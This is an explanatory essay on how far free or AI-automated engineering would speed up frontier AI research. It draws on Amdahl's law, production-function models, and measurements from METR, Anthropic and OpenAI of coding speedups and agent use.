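# How much of frontier AI progress is limited by engineering labor

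## What AI research consists of and what free engineering would change

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models improve partly because the companies train them on more chips and partly because researchers find better training methods. Finding those methods takes experiments, which require engineering work to build them, chips to run them, and judgment about which ones are worth running. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the engineering. Forecasters disagree widely about how much faster AI would improve if the engineering became free and nothing else changed, with estimates ranging from only a little faster to several times faster.

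### One experiment, from idea to decision

A researcher at an AI company might think its training text contains too much junk and suspect that, with a stricter filter, a model could reach the same level of skill with less computing. Choosing to spend the week on this idea instead of a dozen others takes research judgment, which people in the field also call research taste.

Next, somebody has to write the filter, run it over the data, set up the training, write the tests that will compare the models, and find the bugs in all of it. This work is called research engineering. Two small models then train side by side for some hours or days, one on the old text and one on the filtered text. The chips they use are experiment compute, which is computing power that a company uses to test ideas rather than to train or serve its main models.

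If the filtered model scores slightly higher, the gain may be real. It may also come from a bug that gave that model extra training steps, or from a filter that happened to keep text resembling the test questions. Researchers again need judgment to tell these explanations apart, and then to decide whether to drop the idea, try it on a larger model, or put it into the next main training run.

Larger trials are often unavoidable because small ones can mislead. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for the observation that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Small trials can also understate an innovation's value. In measurements the essay reviews, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the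 LSTM with about 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

Labor and chips therefore limit each other. As Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and without researchers there would be no experiments worth running on it.

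Real research has more steps than the filter story, but companies and forecasters draw the line between engineering and judgment in roughly the same place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* classes code, infrastructure and overseeing the training as engineering, and choosing experiments, interpreting them and picking the next idea as research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use AI, divides the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI took the phases from Epoch AI, which drew up a task list for AI research because O*NET, the standard American catalogue of occupations, was too vague for tracking automation. One O*NET entry for the closest job reads "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software."

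Building is engineering, deciding is judgment, and designing is some of both, since it covers research ideas as well as engineering specifications. Any estimate of what "free engineering" would do therefore depends a little on how much of designing is counted as engineering.

A company runs many such experiments at once. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, sketches a typical month in which most of the compute goes into one big training run. The teams share the rest, each doing about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to test and debug the code. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments.

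If that sketch is right, the chips are already busy, so faster coding can speed up research only by getting more out of the same chips. It could do this, for instance, by catching a bug before it ruins a run, or by letting the best project take over the chips as soon as its next experiment is ready.

### Software progress and effective compute

An improved filter is an example of software progress, which is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and training methods, with training compute held fixed. Training compute is the computing power used to train a given model, and it grows when a company buys or rents more chips. Free engineering would affect software progress but would not, at least directly, add chips.

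Researchers combine the gains from better software and more training compute in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, its improved methods could produce the same model with a third of the compute, an efficiency gain of 3. The company has also tripled its training compute to 300 units. Its effective compute is now 300 × 3 = 900 units, because last year's methods would have needed 900 units to produce this year's model. Effective compute has grown ninefold, by a factor of 3 from software and 3 from training compute.

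The real rate of software progress is poorly known. The Epoch AI essay offers a guess of about 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and notes that the guess might differ on another day. Published estimates are based on few models and often rely on guesses about how much compute went into those models.

Two other findings in the essay complicate the separation in the example. Much of the measured gain probably comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Also, some methods, such as the Transformer, help more as models get larger, so part of what looks like software progress may come from buying more chips. To the extent that it does, no amount of engineering would reproduce the gain on a fixed supply of compute.

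### How Anthropic divides its compute

Companies have only recently begun to publish how they use their chips, and Anthropic has published the most detail. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

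In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers disclose how they allocate compute, and reported Anthropic's own allocation for the week of July 13 to 20. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report on the release, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The safety share was about 12% when counting only the R&D work that AI carried out. Anthropic considers these shares conservative because it did not count work that served both capability and safety as safety research, and because it excluded the compute for its safety classifiers. It also notes that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute does not necessarily mean a small research effort.

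The remaining 94% or so includes everything from the largest training runs to mixed projects and small tests of new ideas, so R&D compute is an upper limit on experiment compute. It may be well above experiment compute if Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that the big training run uses most of the chips.

Companies also move chips between uses. In August 2026 OpenAI placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that the company analyzed. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers had other uses waiting, which is consistent with chips seldom being idle.

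### Free engineering, stated exactly

In the thought experiment, research engineering costs nothing and takes no time. Debugged, well-optimized code for any experiment exists as soon as a researcher specifies the experiment, and someone competent watches every run. The company has the same chips it would have had anyway, including those on order. It also has the same people, who are no better at choosing experiments or interpreting results but get back the hours they used to spend on code.

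If engineering were free, the researcher with the filter would no longer spend days programming. The training run would still take as long as it does on good code, and the researcher would still have to decide whether the result is real and what to try next.

No actual AI system quite matches this, because AI coders need chips too. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for the compute needed in their definition of a superhuman coder, a hypothetical AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, only faster and more cheaply. By their definition, a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 of these agents per human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. That is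 close enough to free for most purposes. Anthropic already describes the "doing" in research as taking almost no human time, though it still uses compute.

Full automation of research is a much stronger assumption, since the AI would supply the judgment as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland have a separate milestone for it, the superhuman AI researcher. They forecast that the superhuman coder would make software progress about 5 times as fast and the researcher about 25 times. They say both numbers are guesses, but the gap between them is a reason not to use arguments about fully automated research to settle what free engineering would do.

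An AI good enough to do all the coding would probably have some research judgment too, so coding may not be automated on its own. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or very nearly one. Today's systems fall short of both. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

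### Four speedups that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI makes research "five times faster" may mean any of four things.

Coding speedup is how many times more code of equal value a person produces per hour with AI than without it. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

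When code takes little effort to produce, people also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on those fixes, so the company did not gain the equivalent of four years of its most important engineering. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to account for this in a survey of AI users by asking separately about speed and about value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable."

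Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which a researcher's total effective output increases. Kwa notes that writing 8 times as much code does not produce 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Researchers spend the rest of their time reading results, debating what they mean and planning the next run.

R&D speedup is how many times faster a company's software progress goes because of AI assistance. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the speedup as 5 if one week with AI produces as much progress as five weeks without it. A company whose researchers each become twice as productive may not reach a speedup of 2, because they still share the same chips. In the forecast for the superhuman coder, code gets written about 100 times faster, but software progress goes only about 5 times faster.

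Overall speedup also counts growth in training compute, which AI coders do not directly affect. In the earlier example, software and chips each contributed a factor of 3 in a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. With an R&D speedup of 2, software would deliver two years of gains in one, a factor of 9, while chips would still contribute a factor of 3. Effective compute would then grow 27-fold in the year. At the old pace, that would have taken a year and a half, so the overall speedup is 1.5.

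Free engineering would affect coding first, then researcher productivity, then software progress, and finally AI capabilities as a whole. The effect will usually shrink along the way, but there is dispute about how much.

On the bottleneck view, the gain from free engineering stays small because compute, judgment and other slow steps soon limit progress. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. OpenAI leans toward this view. It expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, with compute as a further limit that may matter more over time.

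On the acceleration view, free engineering would make AI progress several times faster despite those limits, because abundant engineering gets more out of each chip and lets each researcher direct far more work. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now excels at this kind of work.

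## How the slowest step limits the gain

Suppose a research project takes ten days, seven of engineering and three of other work. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the seven days shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 3.7 days, which is about 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI cut the engineering time to zero, the project would still take three days, so the speedup cannot exceed 10/3, or about 3.3.

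Amdahl's law is the general formula for this arithmetic:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Engineering's share of research time | Engineering 2× as fast | 10× as fast | 100× as fast | Free |
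|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If engineering takes half the total time, an AI that makes it ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 that instantaneous engineering would give. If engineering takes 90% of the time, the same AI gives a factor of about 5.3, just over half the maximum of 10. The maximum is also much more sensitive to engineering's share when that share is high. Moving the share from 50% to 55% raises the maximum only from 2 to 2.2, while moving it from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum to 20.

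Amdahl (1967) first made this argument, without equations, against proposals to build faster computers by joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping" that moved data around, and these apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve that share but doubted that anyone could cut it by a factor of three. The housekeeping alone would then limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor, no matter how many processors did the rest.

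The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, which is roughly true of one researcher's project but less true of a whole company. If a company's chips are already running other teams' experiments, the company may gain less than an estimate based on its researchers' time sheets.

### Many activities, a few of them stubborn

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, used the law to argue against the AI 2027 forecast. In that forecast, the milestones after the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher have AI research going 250 and then 2,000 times as fast as with humans alone. Newman called such numbers "pricing to perfection" because they leave no room for even a small step that AI cannot speed up. Newman wrote that, in practice, Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speedups as small as 2.

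According to Newman, AI research involves much more than designing, running and analyzing experiments. Companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, check models for safety and judge them informally by using them. New kinds of work keep appearing. For example, a model meant to be good at legal analysis or business planning may need specialists to help produce its training data and judge its answers. AI will take over some of this work later than the rest.

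In the comments under the post, Newman gave a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but barely helps with the last ten. Those ten are at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

A ceiling of 100 conflicts with a forecast of 2,000, but it is well above the fivefold gain that the same forecast expects from a superhuman coder. For the ceiling to fall below five, the activities that AI does not help with would have to make up more than 20% of the work. That is much more plausible when AI does only the engineering, because all the choosing and interpreting then counts as work without help.

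Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection with the counterexample of an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, better choices could more than double the rate of progress. Newman answered that research has too many different parts for a gain in one to make up for the lack of gains in the others, and that AI would probably learn to implement experiments long before it learned to choose them well. The counterexample also doesn't help the case for free engineering, because there AI supplies the implementation and the choice of experiments doesn't improve.

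Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected for a different reason. He thought Newman had misread the milestones. On Greenblatt's reading, an AI counts as a superhuman coder only once it beats all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, including the one that is hardest for AI. An AI that still struggled with an important engineering task would not have reached the milestone. One of the forecast's authors thought this reading slightly too strict, since an AI could be worse at a few activities and still do the whole job many times faster, but agreed with the general idea.

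Newman accepted the point in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, and withdrew the expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reached each milestone. AI takes longer to reach a milestone defined by its weakest skill, so Newman considered moving the expected dates later.

The reply is weaker for the superhuman coder than for the later milestones. A superhuman coder has no weak spots in engineering but may have many in the rest of research, where a superhuman researcher has none. Greenblatt granted that the argument from many activities still applies to the superhuman coder but doubted that it would make a large difference.

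The two also disagreed about whether speed can make up for mediocre skill. Greenblatt pointed out that if AI were only as good as people at the ten stubborn activities but did them 30 times as fast, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000. Newman replied that speed helps little when the output is too poor to use, giving the example of many very fast AIs that choose experiments badly. Newman's case is the relevant one if engineering is free but judgment is unchanged.

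Greenblatt thought Newman should have argued about compute. If the thousand best mathematicians were each copied a billion times and every copy ran at 1,000 times human speed, mathematics would presumably go more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many kinds of tasks, so the variety of tasks in AI research would not be the reason if AI research could not speed up as much in the same way. The obvious difference is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Newman's follow-up lists fixed supplies of compute, human-made data and human experts among the remaining reasons for doubt.

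### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work after one part gets faster. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from Sandia National Laboratories where this assumption did not hold. Three physics programs, with between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work that had to run in sequence, ran on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for them, but the Sandia team got 1,016 to 1,021.

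The team did this by solving larger problems. Given a more powerful machine, physicists use a finer grid or more time steps and wait about as long as before. Loading the program and starting it up take no longer for a large problem than for a small one, so the sequential part shrinks as a share of the total. Gustafson credited a colleague, E. Barsis, with a formula for this case:

S = (1 − q) + q × s

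Here q is the share of time that the faster part takes up after the speedup. A researcher who still spends 70% of the week on engineering, but does it ten times as fast, completes in one week what used to take 0.3 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 weeks. The gain was 2.7 under Amdahl's formula, where engineering took up 70% of the time before the speedup.

Amdahl's formula and the Gustafson–Barsis formula give the same speedup for the same job when each is given the right sequential share. Amdahl's formula uses the share of running time on one processor, while the Gustafson–Barsis formula uses the share on many. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of a program on ten processors that spends 60% of its running time in sequence. The Gustafson–Barsis formula gives a speedup of 4.6. Putting the same 60% into Amdahl's formula gives 1.6, which is wrong because the 60% was measured on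 ten processors. If that run takes one unit of time, the job would take 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 units on one processor, with only 13% of it in sequence. With 13%, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies. AI already does much of the coding, so a survey that asks researchers how they spend their time today measures engineering's share after a speedup. Putting that share into Amdahl's formula would make engineering look less important than it was before the speedup.

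The Gustafson–Barsis formula does not show whether the additional work is worth as much as the original work. Sandia's physicists had a use for finer grids, and AI researchers have uses for more engineering, such as optimizing code so that each run needs less chip time. But if they use it to run ten times as many experiments, they need ten times as many decisions and, unless the experiments shrink, ten times the chip time. Much of the slow part of AI research would therefore grow with the amount of work, whereas at Sandia the slow part stayed the same size as the problem grew.

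Researchers can also move to the kinds of research where AI helps most. Suppose a company splits its effort evenly between two equally productive lines of research, and AI makes the first 30 times as fast but doesn't speed up the second. If the company insists on equal progress in both, Amdahl's formula gives a gain of 1.9. If progress in either line is equally valuable, everyone can switch to the first and the gain is 30.

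Diminishing returns would lower that gain. If results in each line grow only with the square root of the effort, the company gains the most by putting about 97% of its people on the first line, and the gain is a factor of 3.9. Progress in one line also cannot always replace progress in another. A company that speeds up its training code still has to work out how to grade essays, and Newman doubted that a company could quickly improve its models at subjective tasks without a good way to evaluate their answers.

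### Complements, substitutes and the cases between

How much of this shifting pays off depends on how well engineering can replace the other things research needs. Economists represent this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Kwa uses one to estimate how much more research value a researcher produces by writing more code. The general form is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

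Y = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × R^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is research output, E is the amount of engineering, and R is the amount of everything else, such as experiment compute or judgment. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight a measures how much engineering matters at the start, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The table shows how Y changes as E grows while R stays at 1, with equal weight on the two inputs.

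| σ | 10× the engineering | 100× the engineering | Free engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Strict complements are useful only in fixed proportions, as with cars and wheels. If compute is the scarce input, more engineering adds nothing, because a company cannot turn the hours it saves into chips. Amdahl's law also fixes the proportions, but it allows a gain of 2 when engineering is half the work. The scarce input in that case is the researcher's own time, and a researcher who no longer has to program can spend those hours on the other half of the job.

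*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) describes a version with many research tasks, where a laboratory can move its budget from tasks that AI has made cheap to tasks that still need people. If AI becomes infinitely good at half of the tasks, the gain is 2 with strict complements, as in Amdahl's law, and 4 with σ = 0.5. The gain of 4 is twice the figure in the table because people and money have moved. In this model, a small improvement in AI helps in proportion to machines' share of research spending. That share falls as AI gets better, so each further improvement helps less.

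For any σ below 1, the gain from unlimited engineering has a ceiling, which in the two-input formula is (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)). This ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.8 and a = 0.5, it is 16, and even a hundredfold increase in engineering achieves only a third of that gain. The bottleneck view therefore requires σ to be well below 1, which is a stronger condition than engineering and compute being complements. Estimates of σ for research labor and compute vary widely.

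In a study of ordinary software, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI made writing code much more productive, but that the gains shrank at the later stages of reviewing changes and launching apps. They estimated σ at 0.25 between AI and human effort. Across four app marketplaces, they saw a moderate increase in the number of new apps and no increase in total usage. Applying the 0.25 directly to AI research would be a mistake, because people's limited time for apps limits total usage however good the code is, while an AI company running experiments for its own use does not have to find customers for each one.

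The formula also helps evaluate an argument for large speedups that a commenter made to Newman under the follow-up post. The commenter imagined an AI company with OpenAI's compute but only 300 employees, who are no better than the median American machine-learning researcher and who think and write code 100 times as slowly as normal. It would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. If worse and slower researchers can slow a company that much, the commenter argued, then better and faster ones should speed it up greatly.

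That symmetry depends on σ. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, cutting engineering to a hundredth makes research about 50 times slower, but multiplying it by 100 makes research only twice as fast. At σ = 1, the same changes make research ten times slower or ten times faster. The commenter knew that the symmetry could fail but doubted that it would fail badly. The imaginary company also has worse judgment and fewer people, so even a symmetrical result would overstate what engineering alone can do.

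Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1, where the formula becomes Y = E^a × R^(1 − a). Economists like it because it is simple, and it may fit well over modest changes. With equal weights, every doubling of engineering raises output by 41%, so the formula puts no limit on the gain from adding engineering. That cannot be right at the extreme, because once the code for a given experiment has no bugs and uses all of a chip's arithmetic, more engineering cannot improve it.

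Values of σ above 1 have a stranger implication, that a company with enough engineering could make progress with no chips at all. Engineering may still substitute for chips up to a point, for example by getting the same answer from a smaller run, but a single constant σ can't represent easy savings that run out. An estimate based on doubling or tripling engineering may therefore poorly predict what happens when engineering is free.

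### Code review at Anthropic

The limiting step can also change as companies respond to it. At Anthropic, AI made code so quick to write that human review became a new bottleneck. The company describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law at work in an organization. It responded by having Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

Once a company has automated writing code, it has more reason to automate review next, because saving the same number of hours gives a larger speedup. Suppose a code change originally took six hours to write, two to review and two to decide on. Automating only the review would have cut the total from ten hours to eight, a speedup of 1.25. Once writing takes no time, automating review cuts the total from four hours to two, a speedup of 2.

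Anthropic's automated reviewer is still some way from replacing human reviewers. In the company's test on past code changes, it caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Amdahl noted in 1967 that computer designers kept overcoming bottlenecks, but that any that remained had probably lasted because they were hard to remove.

Code review is part of engineering, so in the thought experiment this bottleneck would disappear along with the work of writing code, but another would remain. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

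## How much faster AI has made the engineering

Measuring a coding speedup requires comparing what an engineer produces with AI to what the same engineer would have produced without it, and nobody can observe both. Researchers have therefore run randomized trials, asked engineers for estimates, had AI models estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand, and compared companies' output with earlier years. The results range from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to a speedup of more than 45 times in the summer of 2026. AI improved a great deal in between, but much of the range comes from the methods counting different things.

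### Randomized trials

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude models of the time. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

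The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because it used tools from early 2025. The developers also knew their own code unusually well, which left less for an AI to contribute. But their misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because many later estimates depend on people's impressions of how fast they work. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

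METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but this time many developers did not want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them by hand. AI would presumably have helped a lot with those tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result clearly ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger and decided to change the trial's design.

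The old design also gave developers one task at a time, with or without AI. That made sense when AI suggested lines of code as a person typed, but it fits poorly with coding agents, which write and run code on their own while the developer starts another agent on something else. In a later study of its own staff, METR concluded that the one-task format may understate what AI can do, and that future trials should let people work on several tasks at once or give them larger ones.

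In a newer study design, everyone gets AI but the model varies. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) as much as possible. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

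That is a large gain for a few months of model development, on a task that AI companies care about. But it is one task with an easily measured goal, and the pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the gain from a newer model rather than from AI overall. Multiplying a series of such comparisons, each model against the one before, would give the gain over working without AI only if the tasks stayed the same, and a task hard enough to separate the newest models may be one that nobody would have attempted by hand.

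### Asking the engineers

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover all of a person's work. In METR's 2026 survey of AI users, respondents estimated their gain at around 2×. To make that estimate, they had to imagine doing their work without AI, which people who have used coding agents every day for a year may not do very accurately.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work they take on only because AI makes it easy. The company expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times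 faster.

Anthropic's employees had a stronger model than the public could use at the time, and probably more practice with such tools than most of METR's respondents, so some of the gap between 2 and 4 may be real. If they overestimated themselves by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, their true gain would have been about 2.7. But their error could have been smaller, because they know the tools much better than those developers did, or larger, because they work for the company that makes them.

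The poll asked about output, not only about code, so the median of 4 is harder to explain by faster coding alone. By Amdahl's law, even if AI made engineering instantaneous, a person's whole job would go four times as fast only if engineering had taken up at least 75% of it. Either engineering used to fill most of these people's time, or AI was already helping with other parts of the job, or many of them answered with their coding in mind.

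An AI could produce a gain of that size even if it cannot do the job alone. In survey results from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos Preview, which METR (2026) reviewed in July, only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it.

### Estimates from work transcripts

Coding agents record everything they do, so researchers can estimate a speedup without asking anyone to give up AI. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One AI model condensed each transcript, and a second estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to do the work by hand, excluding failed attempts and time spent setting up agents.

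METR divided this estimate by the time the person had actually spent. It measured that time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, with each window counted once even if several agents were running. The resulting factor ranged from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another.

METR checked the model's guesses against 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too long than too short. With errors of that size, the method can distinguish a speedup of 1 from 10, but not reliably 3 from 5. Several of the staff also estimated their own speedup on the same kind of work, and all of them gave a lower number than the model's central estimate, which is some reassurance about the 2025 result.

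The range of 1.5 to 13 is better read as an upper limit than an estimate. People use coding agents on tasks they expect the agents to do well, so the transcripts leave out the work that AI is bad at. The transcripts also include work that people would not have done without AI. METR found that this was true of three and a half of one staff member's eight code changes, and that those three and a half accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. The method also counts time only around typed messages, so it may miss long stretches spent reading an agent's code.

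Most people also do things other than coding. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, with a speedup of 4, and four hours in meetings. That person completes 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, an overall speedup of 2.5 by the Gustafson–Barsis formula.

The person with the highest factor kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel could explain much of the spread in factors from 1.5 to 13. Running more agents could also mean that this person found more low-priority tasks to hand out, and METR could not separate the two explanations.

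### Code output at Anthropic

Counting code compares a company's output with its own past, so it doesn't require guessing how long each task would have taken without AI. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude began working on its own for long periods. Because output had been flat for years, the eightfold rise by the second quarter of 2026 is hard to attribute to anything but AI.

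Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing gave a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level, the news site Infobae reported. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Going from 8 to 45 in a single quarter means that code per engineer grew more than fivefold, but the value of an engineer's work is very unlikely to have grown that much. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, since the earlier one describes code merged by a typical engineer and the later one code contributed per engineer. Even if they do, an engineer who was carefully reading all of that code in the spring could not have been reading all of it in the fall. A good share of the growth is probably code that people would once have considered not worth writing, or that only other AI agents check.

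So 45, like 8, is not a coding speedup. But it is clear from the counts that typing out code is no longer a constraint at Anthropic. One employee reported not having personally written any code for about five months.

Bad code creates engineering work later, so the real saving depends on the code's quality. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, although they did not all agree. The company also tracks how often Claude Code finishes a task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges the results, so the rate could be too high if that model is lenient toward work like its own.

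Anthropic describes one of these open-ended tasks in detail. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour working days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster, but Anthropic picked this example because it went well.

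Outsiders can verify little of this. Evaluators saw internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

### Delegation at OpenAI

OpenAI published a broader set of measurements on November 18, 2026, in *The jagged frontier*, the sequel to its September report. OpenAI starts with inputs: how much its researchers use agents, how that use compares with the cost of labor, and where the researchers spend their time. It then looks at the research process and what researchers think of the agents. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks.

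Researchers' use of AI agents has grown very quickly. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of agent output per day in October at the company's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest use reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

At $2,400 a day, the agents would cost $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is in the range of what a company might pay a senior engineer. OpenAI presumably spends less than its own list price to run them, but at this level of use they are still a significant expense compared with labor. Engineering has become cheap per task, and researchers have responded by buying much more of it.

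In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, and until June the agents' total was lower than the humans'. More than two thirds of researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average. These figures don't measure results, since an agent that spends eight hours looking for a bug in the wrong file still adds a full workday.

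The output measures are closer to what matters but harder to attribute to engineering. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the supply of chips also grew a great deal over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI warns that lines of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The capability index is hard to attribute to engineering because a model's benchmark scores depend on training compute, data and ideas as well as coding speed.

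OpenAI's internal technical support provides further evidence. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests moved. Nobody at the company had a reason to make these numbers look good, and they concern debugging, a part of engineering that counts of code don't measure.

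OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Researchers changed what they delegated during those months, so part of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

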